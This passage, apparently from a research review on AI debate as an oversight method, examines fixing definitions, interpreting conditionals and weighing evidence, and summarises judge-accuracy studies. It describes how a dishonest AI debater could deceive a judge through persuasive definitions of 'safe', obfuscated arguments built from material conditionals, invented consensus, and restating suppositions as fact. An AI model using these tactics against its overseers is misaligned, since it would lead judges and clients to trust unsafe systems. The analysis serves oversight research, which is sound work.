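| Invented vocabulary | GPT-6-astra | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Contracts | GPT-5.6-terra | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Exchange manual | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Exchange manual | GPT-5.6-terra | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| Exchange manual | GPT-6-astra | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| Reddit | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.1% | 18.5% |
| Reddit | GPT-6-astra | 14.6% | 11.9% |

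The contract sample included extra questions that a smaller model found hard. The error rate without definitions was 13.2% when weighted to represent all 6,529 contract questions.

Supplying the definitions corrected 163 of 320 errors on the contract questions but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the questions, since an AI model wrote both the questions and the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source, and both supported the key on 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange manual questions and 18 of the invented vocabulary questions. The invented vocabulary therefore gives more reliable evidence, and there the definitions removed about nine in ten errors.

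The kind of word predicted errors well. On the invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44.2% of questions about common words with a new meaning, 25.3% of those about made-up words and 14.8% of those about words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra's error rates followed the same order. A word's rarity predicted errors very little. The higher error rate on common words with a new meaning is a reason to give a stipulated meaning its own label, such as "safe₁", instead of relying on the judge to apply a special meaning of "safe".

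The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. For common words with a new meaning, DeepSeek's was no better than chance. Repeating the question didn't help much either. DeepSeek had got 168 of these questions wrong, and after ten more attempts at each, its majority answer was still wrong on 110. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on each solution, but extra votes help little if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

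Wu and Xiao used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict where larger models would go wrong. They sorted the contract questions into five groups by the probability Qwen gave to the right answer. GPT-5.6-terra's error rate was 1.0% in the group with the highest probabilities and 52.3% in the group with the lowest. The method also worked for words with their usual meaning, so it identifies hard questions in general. It requires an answer key, which nobody has during a real debate, but a designer could use the method beforehand to find hard questions for testing a judge.

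A judge can't make up for a missing definition by guessing. DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabulary was 69.9% without a definition, 70.8% with an explanation it had written from its own knowledge, and 96.6% with the original definition. Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, accuracy was 90.3% with a paraphrase and 98.2% with the contract's own words. It would therefore be sensible to put the original definition next to every leaf claim that uses the defined word.

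### Very detailed definitions

Another approach is to write a definition that covers as many borderline cases as possible. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) defines harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime this way. Its definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exceptions and worked examples.

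In one study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled real conversations with ChatGPT. They disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in about 24 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and in one per 1,000 when given a long definition. The closer agreement suggests that both models were using the long definition. It doesn't show that the labels were right, since two models can misread a definition in the same way.

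People found the long definitions harder to apply. On a set of harmful requests, three human labellers disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. The difference was small for harassment (43 and 38). Berlin and Swanda found that people often put a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of checking whether it met the given definition. People also labelled death threats as harassment without checking for an identifiable target, which the definition required.

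The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a similar weakness. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, it applied the label too widely. It reacted to alarming words and missed the exceptions, for example by treating a fictional character as a real victim. A long definition may therefore be least useful to the weak judges that debate is meant to help.

Even the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with the models citing different but real provisions of the definition. For instance, one rule covered slurs and another excluded educational material, and the document didn't specify which applied to a lesson containing a slur. In other cases, the AI assistant had abused the user, and the definition didn't specify whether a user counted as a target. The document also used words like "HIGH" and "MODERATE"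 to specify how cautious models should be, but the models interpreted these differently.

In a debate, each side would cite the provision that helped it. This could be useful, because the judge would see both and could rule on which takes priority. But a longer document gives a dishonest debater more provisions to choose from.

### Persuasive definition

A judge who faithfully follows a stipulated definition can also go wrong if the definition is a persuasive one. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced this idea in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition changes what a word describes but keeps most of the word's power to express and arouse feelings, and so redirects people's approval or disapproval.

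Stevenson gives the example of nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was not a poet. They were using "poet" in a very narrow sense, and nobody could refute them by pointing to Pope's verse. But "poet" was still a word of praise, so by withholding it the critics encouraged people not to read him. Stevenson thought it would be foolish to dismiss this as a mere matter of definition. He also noted that such definitions often come with the word "true" or "real", as in "true culture", and that a speaker may use one without realising it. An AI debater could also use one without intending to, since training would reward any definition that won.

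Suppose a debater proposes at the start that "safe" should mean passing at least 38 of the 40 tests. The definition is clear, and it meets the two requirements for a proper stipulation: the word can always be replaced by the longer phrase, and the definition proves nothing new about the program. The judge accepts it, counts 38 passes in the log and correctly finds that the program is safe. Every step of the argument was valid, but the choice of definition had settled the debate before anybody looked at the log. The client sees the verdict and installs the program, trusting it because of what "safe" usually means.

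Cross-examination wouldn't expose this, because a saved copy of the debater would give the same definition every time. The judge's confidence probably wouldn't either, since the models that Casanova and colleagues tested were just as confident with the wrong definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, warns that a model "can be confidently applying the mismatched definition". A better check is to replace "safe" with a word that has no associations, such as "K-rated", and ask whether the client should install a K-rated program. If the case for installing it now looks weak, it relied on the associations of "safe".

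### Three rules for fixing a meaning

Barnes and Christiano had a question-definer decide which definition the judge would use. The question-definer explained the wording of the physics problems without seeing the debates or the answers. They knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other problems from the same book to learn what simplifications its author usually made.

This worked for questions with an intended meaning, and Barnes and Christiano regarded most of the ambiguity as a by-product of their experiment. But "Is the program safe?" may have no intended meaning until somebody chooses one. A question-definer who saw only this question would probably give the ordinary meaning, and Wu and Xiao's results show that such an explanation helps little when a contract uses the word differently. So the question-definer should see the contract but not the debate. Words that debaters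 introduce later, such as "displacement" in the iceberg problem, need a different remedy.

Barnes and Christiano have judges decide which answer is better, instead of which is true, to avoid some disputes about meaning. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, because it asserts that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false, because it takes for granted a king who doesn't exist. A judge doesn't have to settle their disagreement. If one debater answers "Is the King of France bald?" with "yes" and the other with "France has no king", the second answer is clearly better.

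Similarly, "It passed 38 of the 40 tests and will leak records if it is online" is a better answer to the client's question than "yes". A debater gains less from a clever definition of "safe" if the opponent can offer an answer that doesn't use the word. But the rule also lets the judge set aside a stipulation. If a contract requires payment only for a program that passes all 40 tests, a judge might think "yes, for practical purposes" is the more helpful answer, even though it is wrong under the contract. The rule suits clients who want to know what a program does, but is much less suitable when something depends on whether the program meets an agreed definition. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how much either of their rules helped.

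In competitive policy debate, an activity for American school and university students, the two sides can argue openly about the definition. The 2019–20 school resolution was that the United States should substantially reduce its arms sales. One team, the affirmative, defends a specific plan, such as ending sales to one country. The other team can object that the plan isn't topical, meaning it falls outside the resolution. It might define "substantially" as "by at least a quarter", show that the plan would cut sales by less, and argue that its definition is better for the debate. The affirmative can reply that the plan does meet this definition, or propose a different one.

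Judges usually decide topicality first. If the plan isn't topical, the affirmative loses, however good the plan is. Judges choose between definitions by asking, for example, whether the other team could have predicted this one and whether it leaves both sides enough to argue about. They don't have to decide what a word like "substantially" really means. Some judges pick the better of the two definitions, while others accept the affirmative's if it is reasonable.

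An AI debate about the program could begin the same way, with the critic proposing that "safe" means passing all 40 tests and the defender proposing that 38 is enough. The critic could point out that the client would expect a program called "safe" to pass every test, so a persuasive definition would meet at least some opposition. Student judges hear the arguments about the definition and the plan in the same speeches, so when they choose a definition, they already know which team it would help. An AI protocol could do better by having the judge choose a definition before seeing the test log.

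The main drawback of letting debaters challenge definitions is the time it takes. In student debates, the negative team sometimes argues that a plan is off-topic just to make the affirmative team spend time answering, because the affirmative normally gains nothing by winning the point. An AI debater would probably learn to do the same unless losing an argument about a definition reduced its reward. But too large a penalty would also discourage an honest debater from challenging a bad definition.

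## How can a debate settle a claim about a hypothetical?

After a judge has fixed what "safe" means, the client still has to decide whether to install the program, which depends on what would happen if it did. Anyone who reviews an action in advance faces this problem. Irving and colleagues proposed debates about actions as well as questions, with a separate debate for each action when an AI system takes several in a row. Their holiday example relies on conditional claims. The late passport counts against Bali only because it supports the claim "If you choose Bali, you won't be able to go." If the traveller goes to Alaska instead, nobody will find out whether that claim was true.

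In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A debate might help by making the reasoning explicit, but the debaters first need to agree on what "if" means in the claim.

### Three readings of "if"

Suppose one debater claims, "If the client installs the program, no records will leak," and the critic denies it. Let A stand for "the client installs the program" and B for "no records leak".

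The simplest reading of "if A, then B", which logicians call the material conditional, makes it false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces this reading to the ancient Greek logician Philo of Megara and notes that it seems to work well for mathematical proofs. It works badly for decisions, because if the client never installs the program, both the defender's claim and "If the client installs the program, every record will leak" are true. To refute the defender, the critic would have to show that the client installed the program and that records leaked, which is what the review is meant to prevent.

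A second reading comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He described two people who argue about "if A, then B" while unsure about A. They add A to what they know, for the sake of argument, and then discuss how likely B is. The result is a conditional probability:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

This can be very different from the probability that the material conditional is true. Say there is a 10% chance that the client installs the program, and a 90% chance that records leak if it does. The material conditional is false only if the client installs the program and records leak, which is 9% likely, so the defender's claim, read as a material conditional, is 91% likely to be true. But the probability of no leak given that the client installs the program is only 10%.

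On the counterfactual reading, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, the claim is about a situation that may never occur. For Stalnaker, "If the client had installed the program, no records would have leaked" is true if no records leak in the possible situation most like the real one except that the client installs the program. Lewis allowed several situations to be equally close to the real one and required that no records leak in any of them. If the program leaks at random half the time it runs, "it would have leaked" and "it would not have leaked" are both false on Lewis's account, so two debaters defending opposite answers could both be wrong.

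Ordinary conditionals differ from counterfactual ones, as two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the pair from Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," since somebody killed him. They can still reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Now suppose customer records have turned up on an outside server. If the program didn't send them, something else did. But it doesn't follow that if the program hadn't sent them, something else would have. A debater could easily prove the first claim and then argue that removing the program would be pointless.

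### Why the judge should give a probability

Except in trivial cases, "if A, then B" cannot be an ordinary statement whose probability of being true is P(B | A). Lewis proved this after Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, set out to connect his account of conditionals with conditional probability.

Suppose the equation held whatever we learned, and that a leak and no leak are both possible if the client installs the program. If we learned that no records leaked, B would be certain, so the conditional would have to be certain too. If we learned that some did leak, the conditional would have to have a probability of 0. Its probability before we learn either is the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

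P(if A, then B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

So P(B | A) would have to equal P(B), which would mean installing the program could never affect the chance of a leak. *Tenable conditionals* quotes a philosopher who called one version of the equation "the most comprehensibly refuted thesis in philosophy".

Adams avoided the problem by denying that a conditional states a fact. He held that "if A, then B" expresses the conditional probability P(B | A), and restricted this account to conditionals that don't contain other conditionals. A debate protocol can do something similar by asking the judge how likely B is, supposing A, instead of whether the conditional is true. The protocol should spell this out, because people may not read conditionals this way by default. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that experiments give little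 support to Adams's view as a description of how people judge conditionals.

### What if the antecedent never comes true?

If the client deletes the program without installing it, the three readings call for different evidence.

| Reading | What the claim requires | What can support it if the client never installs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | Either the client doesn't install the program or no records leak | The deletion alone is enough |
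| Conditional probability | No leak is likely, supposing the client installs it | What people knew beforehand, such as test results and other clients' experience |
| Counterfactual | No records leak in the closest situation where the client installs it | The code, the client's network settings and trials on copies of its machines |

Bruno de Finetti compared conditional probability to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is a heart, the bet is called off. Similarly, no later event can show whether a debater gave the right probability for a leak, but a judge can still ask whether the probability was reasonable given the evidence. Ramsey wrote that for someone already certain that A is false, the only question left is what follows from laws or from a hypothesis, which is closer to the counterfactual reading.

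A reviewer also needs something like the counterfactual reading when the client can still install the program. Suppose that most clients who installed it had no leaks, but only because careful clients tend to install it, and they block outgoing traffic first. The fact that a client has installed the program is then evidence that its records are secure, but it gives a client with an open network no reason to install it. The reviewer needs to know what installing the program would do on this client's machines as they are now.

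A trial on copies of those machines could be enough for this decision. It is harder to say what would have happened in one past case. Suppose a trial randomly assigns clients to an old or a new version of the program, and half the clients in each group have a leak. If one client on the old version had a leak, would it also have had one on the new version?

- If leaks depend only on the client's machine, then yes.
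- If each version leaks on exactly the machines where the other doesn't, then no.

Both explanations predict the same 50% in both groups, so a bigger trial wouldn't distinguish them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the general point that different causal models can predict the same observations, and sometimes the same experimental results, but imply different counterfactuals. It recommends giving a range of answers, or showing how the answer depends on the assumed model, when nobody can verify the assumptions.

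*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a related result about AI systems that learn to predict what follows an action. A system that learns only from what actually happened can't determine by itself what a different action would have caused under the same hidden conditions, however much data it has. The paper's example of a hidden condition is a current pushing a boat. If the current and the steering act as separate forces, a simple correction works well over short periods. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres if it steers left and 14 if it steers right, but the boat steers left and moves only 7. The current would have held the boat back by the same 3 metres if it had steered right, so the corrected estimate for steering right is 7 + (14 − 10) = 11 metres. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

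So a debater who makes a claim about a single past case should have to state an assumption like this one. The opponent can then attack the assumption, for instance by arguing that the current was strong enough to make the rudder useless. Without such an assumption, the two debaters could agree on all the data and still have no way to settle their disagreement.

### Fiat in policy debate

In competitive policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan that the government will probably never adopt. The other team can't win by pointing this out, because a convention called fiat lets everyone assume that the government adopts the plan and argue about its effects. Ethos Debate's *the fallacious fiat* traces the convention to the word "should" in the resolution, which makes the debate about whether the government should adopt the plan, not whether it would.

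Fiat is a practical version of Ramsey's idea, and an AI debate needs it for the same reason. Without it, a defender could argue that the program will do no harm because the client will never install it. That may be true, but it doesn't help the client decide whether to install it.

Student debaters have had to work out how much fiat covers. According to *the limitations of a negative fiat*, they mostly agree that it means supposing that normal government processes have produced the plan and that nothing else has changed. This resembles Stalnaker's closest situation. The same rule would stop a debater from arguing that a client who installed the program would surely have blocked outgoing traffic first. But some other changes may be unavoidable. If the program can't run until someone opens a port in the firewall, the judge should suppose that the port is open too. It would be best to include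 any such change in the question before the debate starts.

Fiat lets debaters assume that a plan is adopted, but not that it will succeed. Critics have long complained that affirmative teams get away with vague plans because judges also assume the plans will work. An AI debater could exploit vagueness in the same way by defending the claim "If the client installs the program correctly, no records will leak" and then treating every leak as proof that the client installed it incorrectly.

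It is less clear what the opposing team may suppose when it offers its own plan, and debaters have disputed this for almost 40 years. In the holiday example, Bob can propose Bali because the traveller could choose to go there. A critic of the program could likewise propose that the client keep its old software. But a critic who proposed that all hackers stop attacking the client would be supposing something the client cannot bring about. A reasonable rule for AI debates would be to allow only alternatives that the decision-maker could choose.

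### Hiding one false claim among many

Fiat keeps a debater from winning just because the antecedent is false. The material conditional doesn't prevent this, because it is true whenever its antecedent is false. Barnes and Christiano used this to show how a debater could defend any false claim.

Let F be the false claim that the program leaks nothing on the client's machines. The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, that has about a 50% chance of being true. As far as the logic is concerned, A can be about anything, such as whether the client's database contains an even number of records. The debater then makes two claims:

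1. A.
2. A ⇒ F, where ⇒ is the material conditional.

Together, these claims imply F, so they can't both be true. If the number of records is even, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. If the number is odd, claim 1 is false, but claim 2 is true because its antecedent is false. Exactly one claim is false either way, but an honest debater who hasn't counted the records doesn't know which to attack, even though they know the program leaks.

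The dishonest debater can now defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks a claim B with a 50% chance of being true and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, it picks a claim C and does the same. This gives four leaf claims, which are easier to check when written without "if".

| Leaf claim | Equivalent claim | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A, or not B | A is false and B is true |
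| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A, or B | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | F, or not A, or not C | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | F, or not A, or C | A is true and C is false |

The four cases in the last column cover every possibility and never overlap, so exactly one leaf claim is false. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf claim has a 25% chance of being false.

At every later split, the debater likewise defends a claim X by picking a new claim D and asserting "X, or not D" and "X, or D". Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, one of them is false, and D determines which. So after *d* splits there are 2^*d* leaf claims, about a million when *d* is 20, and at most one of them is false.

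In the halving method for checking a long computation, the honest debater could always work out which half contained the error. Here, the debater must know whether A is true, then whether B or C is true, and so on. A debater who chose correctly 90% of the time at each split would reach the false leaf claim after 20 splits only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). One who had to guess would reach it about once in a million debates. Barnes and Christiano offered this as a simple model of the obfuscated arguments that appeared in their experiments.

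### Conditioning on earlier answers

Barnes and Christiano's rules let debaters answer with probabilities, and they require each answer to take the opponent's earlier answers as given. Suppose that only two modules of the program can reach the network, and that the honest debater knows one of them leaks records but not which. The dishonest debater claims:

- A: the backup module sends no records.
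- B: the update module sends no records.

If the honest debater gives each claim a probability of 50%, a judge might multiply these and conclude that there is a 25% chance that neither module leaks. The honest debater knows that the chance is zero. Under the rule, the honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely given A, because if the backup module isn't leaking records, the update module must be. The debaters now disagree completely about one claim, and the honest debater can explain why without finding out which module is at fault.

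The rule also removes the advantage of the material conditional. Once the judge supposes A, A ⇒ F is true only if F is true, so

P(A ⇒ F | A) = P(F | A).

The judge would be using Ramsey's reading even if the debater had written a material conditional. For an honest debater who is certain that F is false, the rule gives the four leaf claims above the following probabilities, in order.

| Leaf claim | Probability on its own | Probability given the claims above it |
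|---|---|---|
| A, or not B | 75% | 75% |
| A, or B | 75% | 67% |
| F, or not A, or not C | 75% | 50% |
| F, or not A, or C | 75% | 0% |

Multiplying the figures in the middle column gives F a 32% chance of being true, but the correct answer is zero, which is the product of the last column. The honest debater also knows to attack the last claim, however many splits there are.

But this only helps if the honest debater can persuade the judge that the last claim is false given the others. The honest debater thinks it is false because the program leaks, but whether the program leaks is what the debate was about. If the honest debater has an argument that the judge can follow, the dishonest debater has gained nothing by splitting its claims. But if the honest debater knows only from long experience that programs like this one leak, the judge still sees one debater who says 0% and another who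 says 100%.

Another problem is that small doubts can compound. Suppose the honest debater is 99% sure that the program leaks. The dishonest debater lists seven claims, all of which would certainly be true if the program didn't leak, and each of which has an independent 50% chance of being true if it does. Each claim that the honest debater has to suppose doubles the odds that the program doesn't leak, so seven claims raise them from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99. Given all seven, even the honest debater should think that the program probably doesn't leak. The honest debater would have to attack the claims instead. This can work, because about half of them are false, and a judge who can check one at random has about an even chance of finding a false one. With the same number of splits, the formal construction would have 128 leaf claims, and only one would be false.

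Banning material conditionals wouldn't help, since the dishonest debater could assert "A, or not B" instead. A judge might reject a claim like "The program leaks nothing, or the number of records is odd" as irrelevant. But Barnes and Christiano advised anyone building such an argument to choose claims an honest debater might plausibly make, which would be harder to dismiss.

Honest arguments can also lead to leaf claims on which the debaters barely disagree. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, with about 30 claims in each. The largest disagreement on any leaf claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too demanding. Debaters trained with a suitable scoring rule would have an incentive to state such probabilities accurately,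 but the judge would still have to tell 96% from 100%.

### How well do language models reason from a supposition?

A judge who supposes A must set aside any belief that A is false but keep using everything else it knows. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often failed to do this. It gave 11 models logic problems and told them to rely only on the stated premises. The models averaged 72% accuracy when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The gap was over 30 percentage points for some arguments involving negation, including those of the form "X or Y; not X; so Y". The leaf claims in the construction above have the same "or" form, so a judge like these models would probably handle them badly too.

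In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about causes. For example, they told a model to suppose that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and asked whether heavy rain would help cacti grow. When the supposition contradicted what the models had learned in training, they did little better than guessing. When it only added something new, such as a claim that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%.

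Newer models do much better on some questions about cause and effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the effects of 40 real policies that economists had studied. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. Researchers could measure these effects because the policies had been adopted, and the paper uses studies prominent enough that the models had probably read about them. Accuracy didn't depend on how often a study had been cited, which the paper takes as a sign that the models weren't just remembering results. This is weak evidence, because all 40 studies were prominent.

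Some of the policies had surprising effects. For example, when daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. On questions about the direction of an effect, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when most people would expect the result, but by only 13.8 points when it was surprising. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer hardly helped, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

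He also told the models that analysts agreed the policy had made no difference, a consensus he had invented. On questions about the direction of an effect, accuracy fell from 72% to 34.2%, when guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. This result probably matters most for debate, because a dishonest debater can also invent a consensus, although an opponent would be there to point that out.

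Most hypotheticals have no published answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. GPT-5.4 graded whether each step in an explanation followed from the text and whether the explanation met a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, but this isn't the percentage of questions it got right, since nobody knows the right answers.

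Wang and colleagues looked at the mistakes in answers that scored below 60. In 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models', the explanation departed from the supposition, for instance by returning to how the world really is. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common, appearing in 49% to 70% of weak answers, depending on the model. A critic in a debate could point out either mistake without knowing what would really have happened.

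Models also interpret "if" differently. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people in four languages. In one story, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, the lawn is still unmown, and the question is whether Paul got the money. In stories like this, people answered "no" more than 88% of the time, taking "if" to mean "only if" as well. Eight models did the same, but they also applied this reading to "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Twelve others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table for the material conditional and didn't draw the "only if" conclusion.

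Morosi and colleagues count this literal reading as a failure to reason as people do, but it may be safer for a judge. Suppose the critic argues, "If the program can reach the network, it will leak records." A judge who reads "if" as "if and only if" will conclude that a disconnected program leaks nothing, which the defender claims but nobody has shown. However, the literal reading would be dangerous if it also led a judge to accept every conditional whose antecedent is false. The study doesn't show whether it would, because its questions were about whether the consequent was true, not whether the conditional was.

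Ratings of a conditional also vary with whether the antecedent is relevant to the consequent. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) used sentences such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The television probably will be working, but people rate such sentences as poor because the socks have nothing to do with it. Most of the older Llama and Qwen models in the study also gave lower ratings when the antecedent was irrelevant. Relevance had almost no effect on the larger Llama model's ratings unless it was given examples first, so it might well have accepted a claim that the program is safe if the number of records is even.

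### Judges who reject a premise, and judges who believe it

A judge who doesn't believe a hypothetical's premise may decide the debate on the actual facts, just as many judges ignored the false answer keys that Lee and colleagues gave them. Judges trained to reason at length lost less accuracy when given false keys. On the science questions with a randomly chosen false key, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters lost 49.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the version trained to think before answering lost 13.8. Judges also did worse when the false key contained a famous name.

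*Task Matters* (2025) found the same habit in GPT-4o and, after a different test on GPT-5.2, warned that the habit might be worse in stronger models. But GPT-5 followed the false key almost perfectly in Lee and colleagues' results, which suggests otherwise.

It isn't clear how much reasoning before the verdict helps. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they receive evidence against it. The models were biased towards their earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but extended thinking suppressed the bias. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often still judged an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. These models were prompted to reason this way, whereas the Qwen model had been trained to think at length,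 which may explain some of the difference.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and start to believe something it was only meant to suppose. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) put false statements into routine requests. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected a false date when it saw the statement alone, but accepted the same date when it was part of a writing task. In a debate, a defender could ask the judge to suppose that the client's network is disconnected, then state this as fact a few rounds later. A judge that didn't notice would approve the program for machines that are online.

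One possible remedy is for the protocol to keep a list of suppositions, separate from the claims both sides accept as fact, and show it to the judge with every leaf claim. The judge could also state whether it believes each supposition before reasoning from it. Joishy and colleagues tried something similar by asking models whether a conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed from the premises. This reduced the gap between believable and unbelievable problems from 14 percentage points to 7.

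## How does a debate settle a claim about the world?

A judge can settle a definition by ruling on it and can often check a conditional claim by reasoning. But the judge needs evidence from outside the debate to settle an empirical claim, such as whether the agent's program passed 38 of its 40 tests. Most of that evidence comes through the two debaters, who are both trying to win.

In some experiments, the debaters quote from a text and software checks the quotations. In others, the debaters cite sources but nothing flags a misquotation, and in others still, the judge has only the debaters' word. In the dispute about the program, these would correspond to a checked line from the test log, a debater's summary of the log, and an unsupported claim that the program passed.

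Even a checked quotation shows only that the log contains the words "test 12: passed". The judge still has to infer that the test ran on this version of the program and that no later line overrides the result. A debater also chose which line to quote.

### Stories the judge can't read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. On the hard questions, people who read the whole text get the answer right and most people who skim it for 45 seconds get it wrong. An experimenter can therefore make some participants experts by giving them the text and withholding it from the others.

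The first results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong one. Reading both cases didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about equally well with or without the arguments.

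Michael and colleagues used the same questions and found the ten-point advantage for human debaters over human consultants described earlier (84% against 74%). They had changed several things at once, so the study can't show which change mattered most. Their judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted, whereas judges in the earlier studies had 90 seconds with the text and could skim it and ignore the arguments. The new judges could also ask questions, and the debate continued until the judge ended it, so a debater could never count on the last word.

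Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. They wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the interface highlighted as genuine. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story. GPT-4 debated much worse than the humans. It quoted about a third as much new material per round, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate. Judges were 78% accurate when GPT-4 debated and 80% accurate when it acted as a consultant.

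In these experiments, the answer counted as correct was the one the question's author had marked. Debaters who had read the stories thought about 3% of the marked answers were wrong and another 10% were debatable. Michael and colleagues accept that their judges were partly working out what the question's author had in mind, which is a question about a person rather than the story. A client who asks whether a program is safe hasn't marked an answer, so the debaters would have to find out what the client means.

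Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

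| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The result for debaters is encouraging for training, because developers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing the right answers.

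The 54% for consultancy is partly due to the judge, though. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Since half the consultants were defending a wrong answer, a judge that agrees this often will be right about half the time whatever they argue. Michael added that a later study trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

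### How much of the gain is finding the right passage?

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed by running debates with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer.

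*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives a rough measure of what rebuttal adds by comparing debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

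Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both the easy and the hard questions. Hearing both sides without replies accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. So on this kind of task, most of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge each side's best passages, and much less from the debaters answering each other.

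A search engine could not replace the opponent. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges were less accurate. In about half of the mistakes that judges made with consultants, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent has a reason to look for that passage. Michael and colleagues also suggest that an opponent's silence can replace a quotation, since a judge has more reason to believe a claim that a well-informed rival has not disputed.

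But a debater can settle a claim by quoting a passage only if a decisive one exists and the judge can understand it. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because without it a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that DeepMind researchers got no positive results when a weaker AI model judged debates about science and general knowledge with no text to quote, and that results on tasks in mathematics, code and logic have been mixed.

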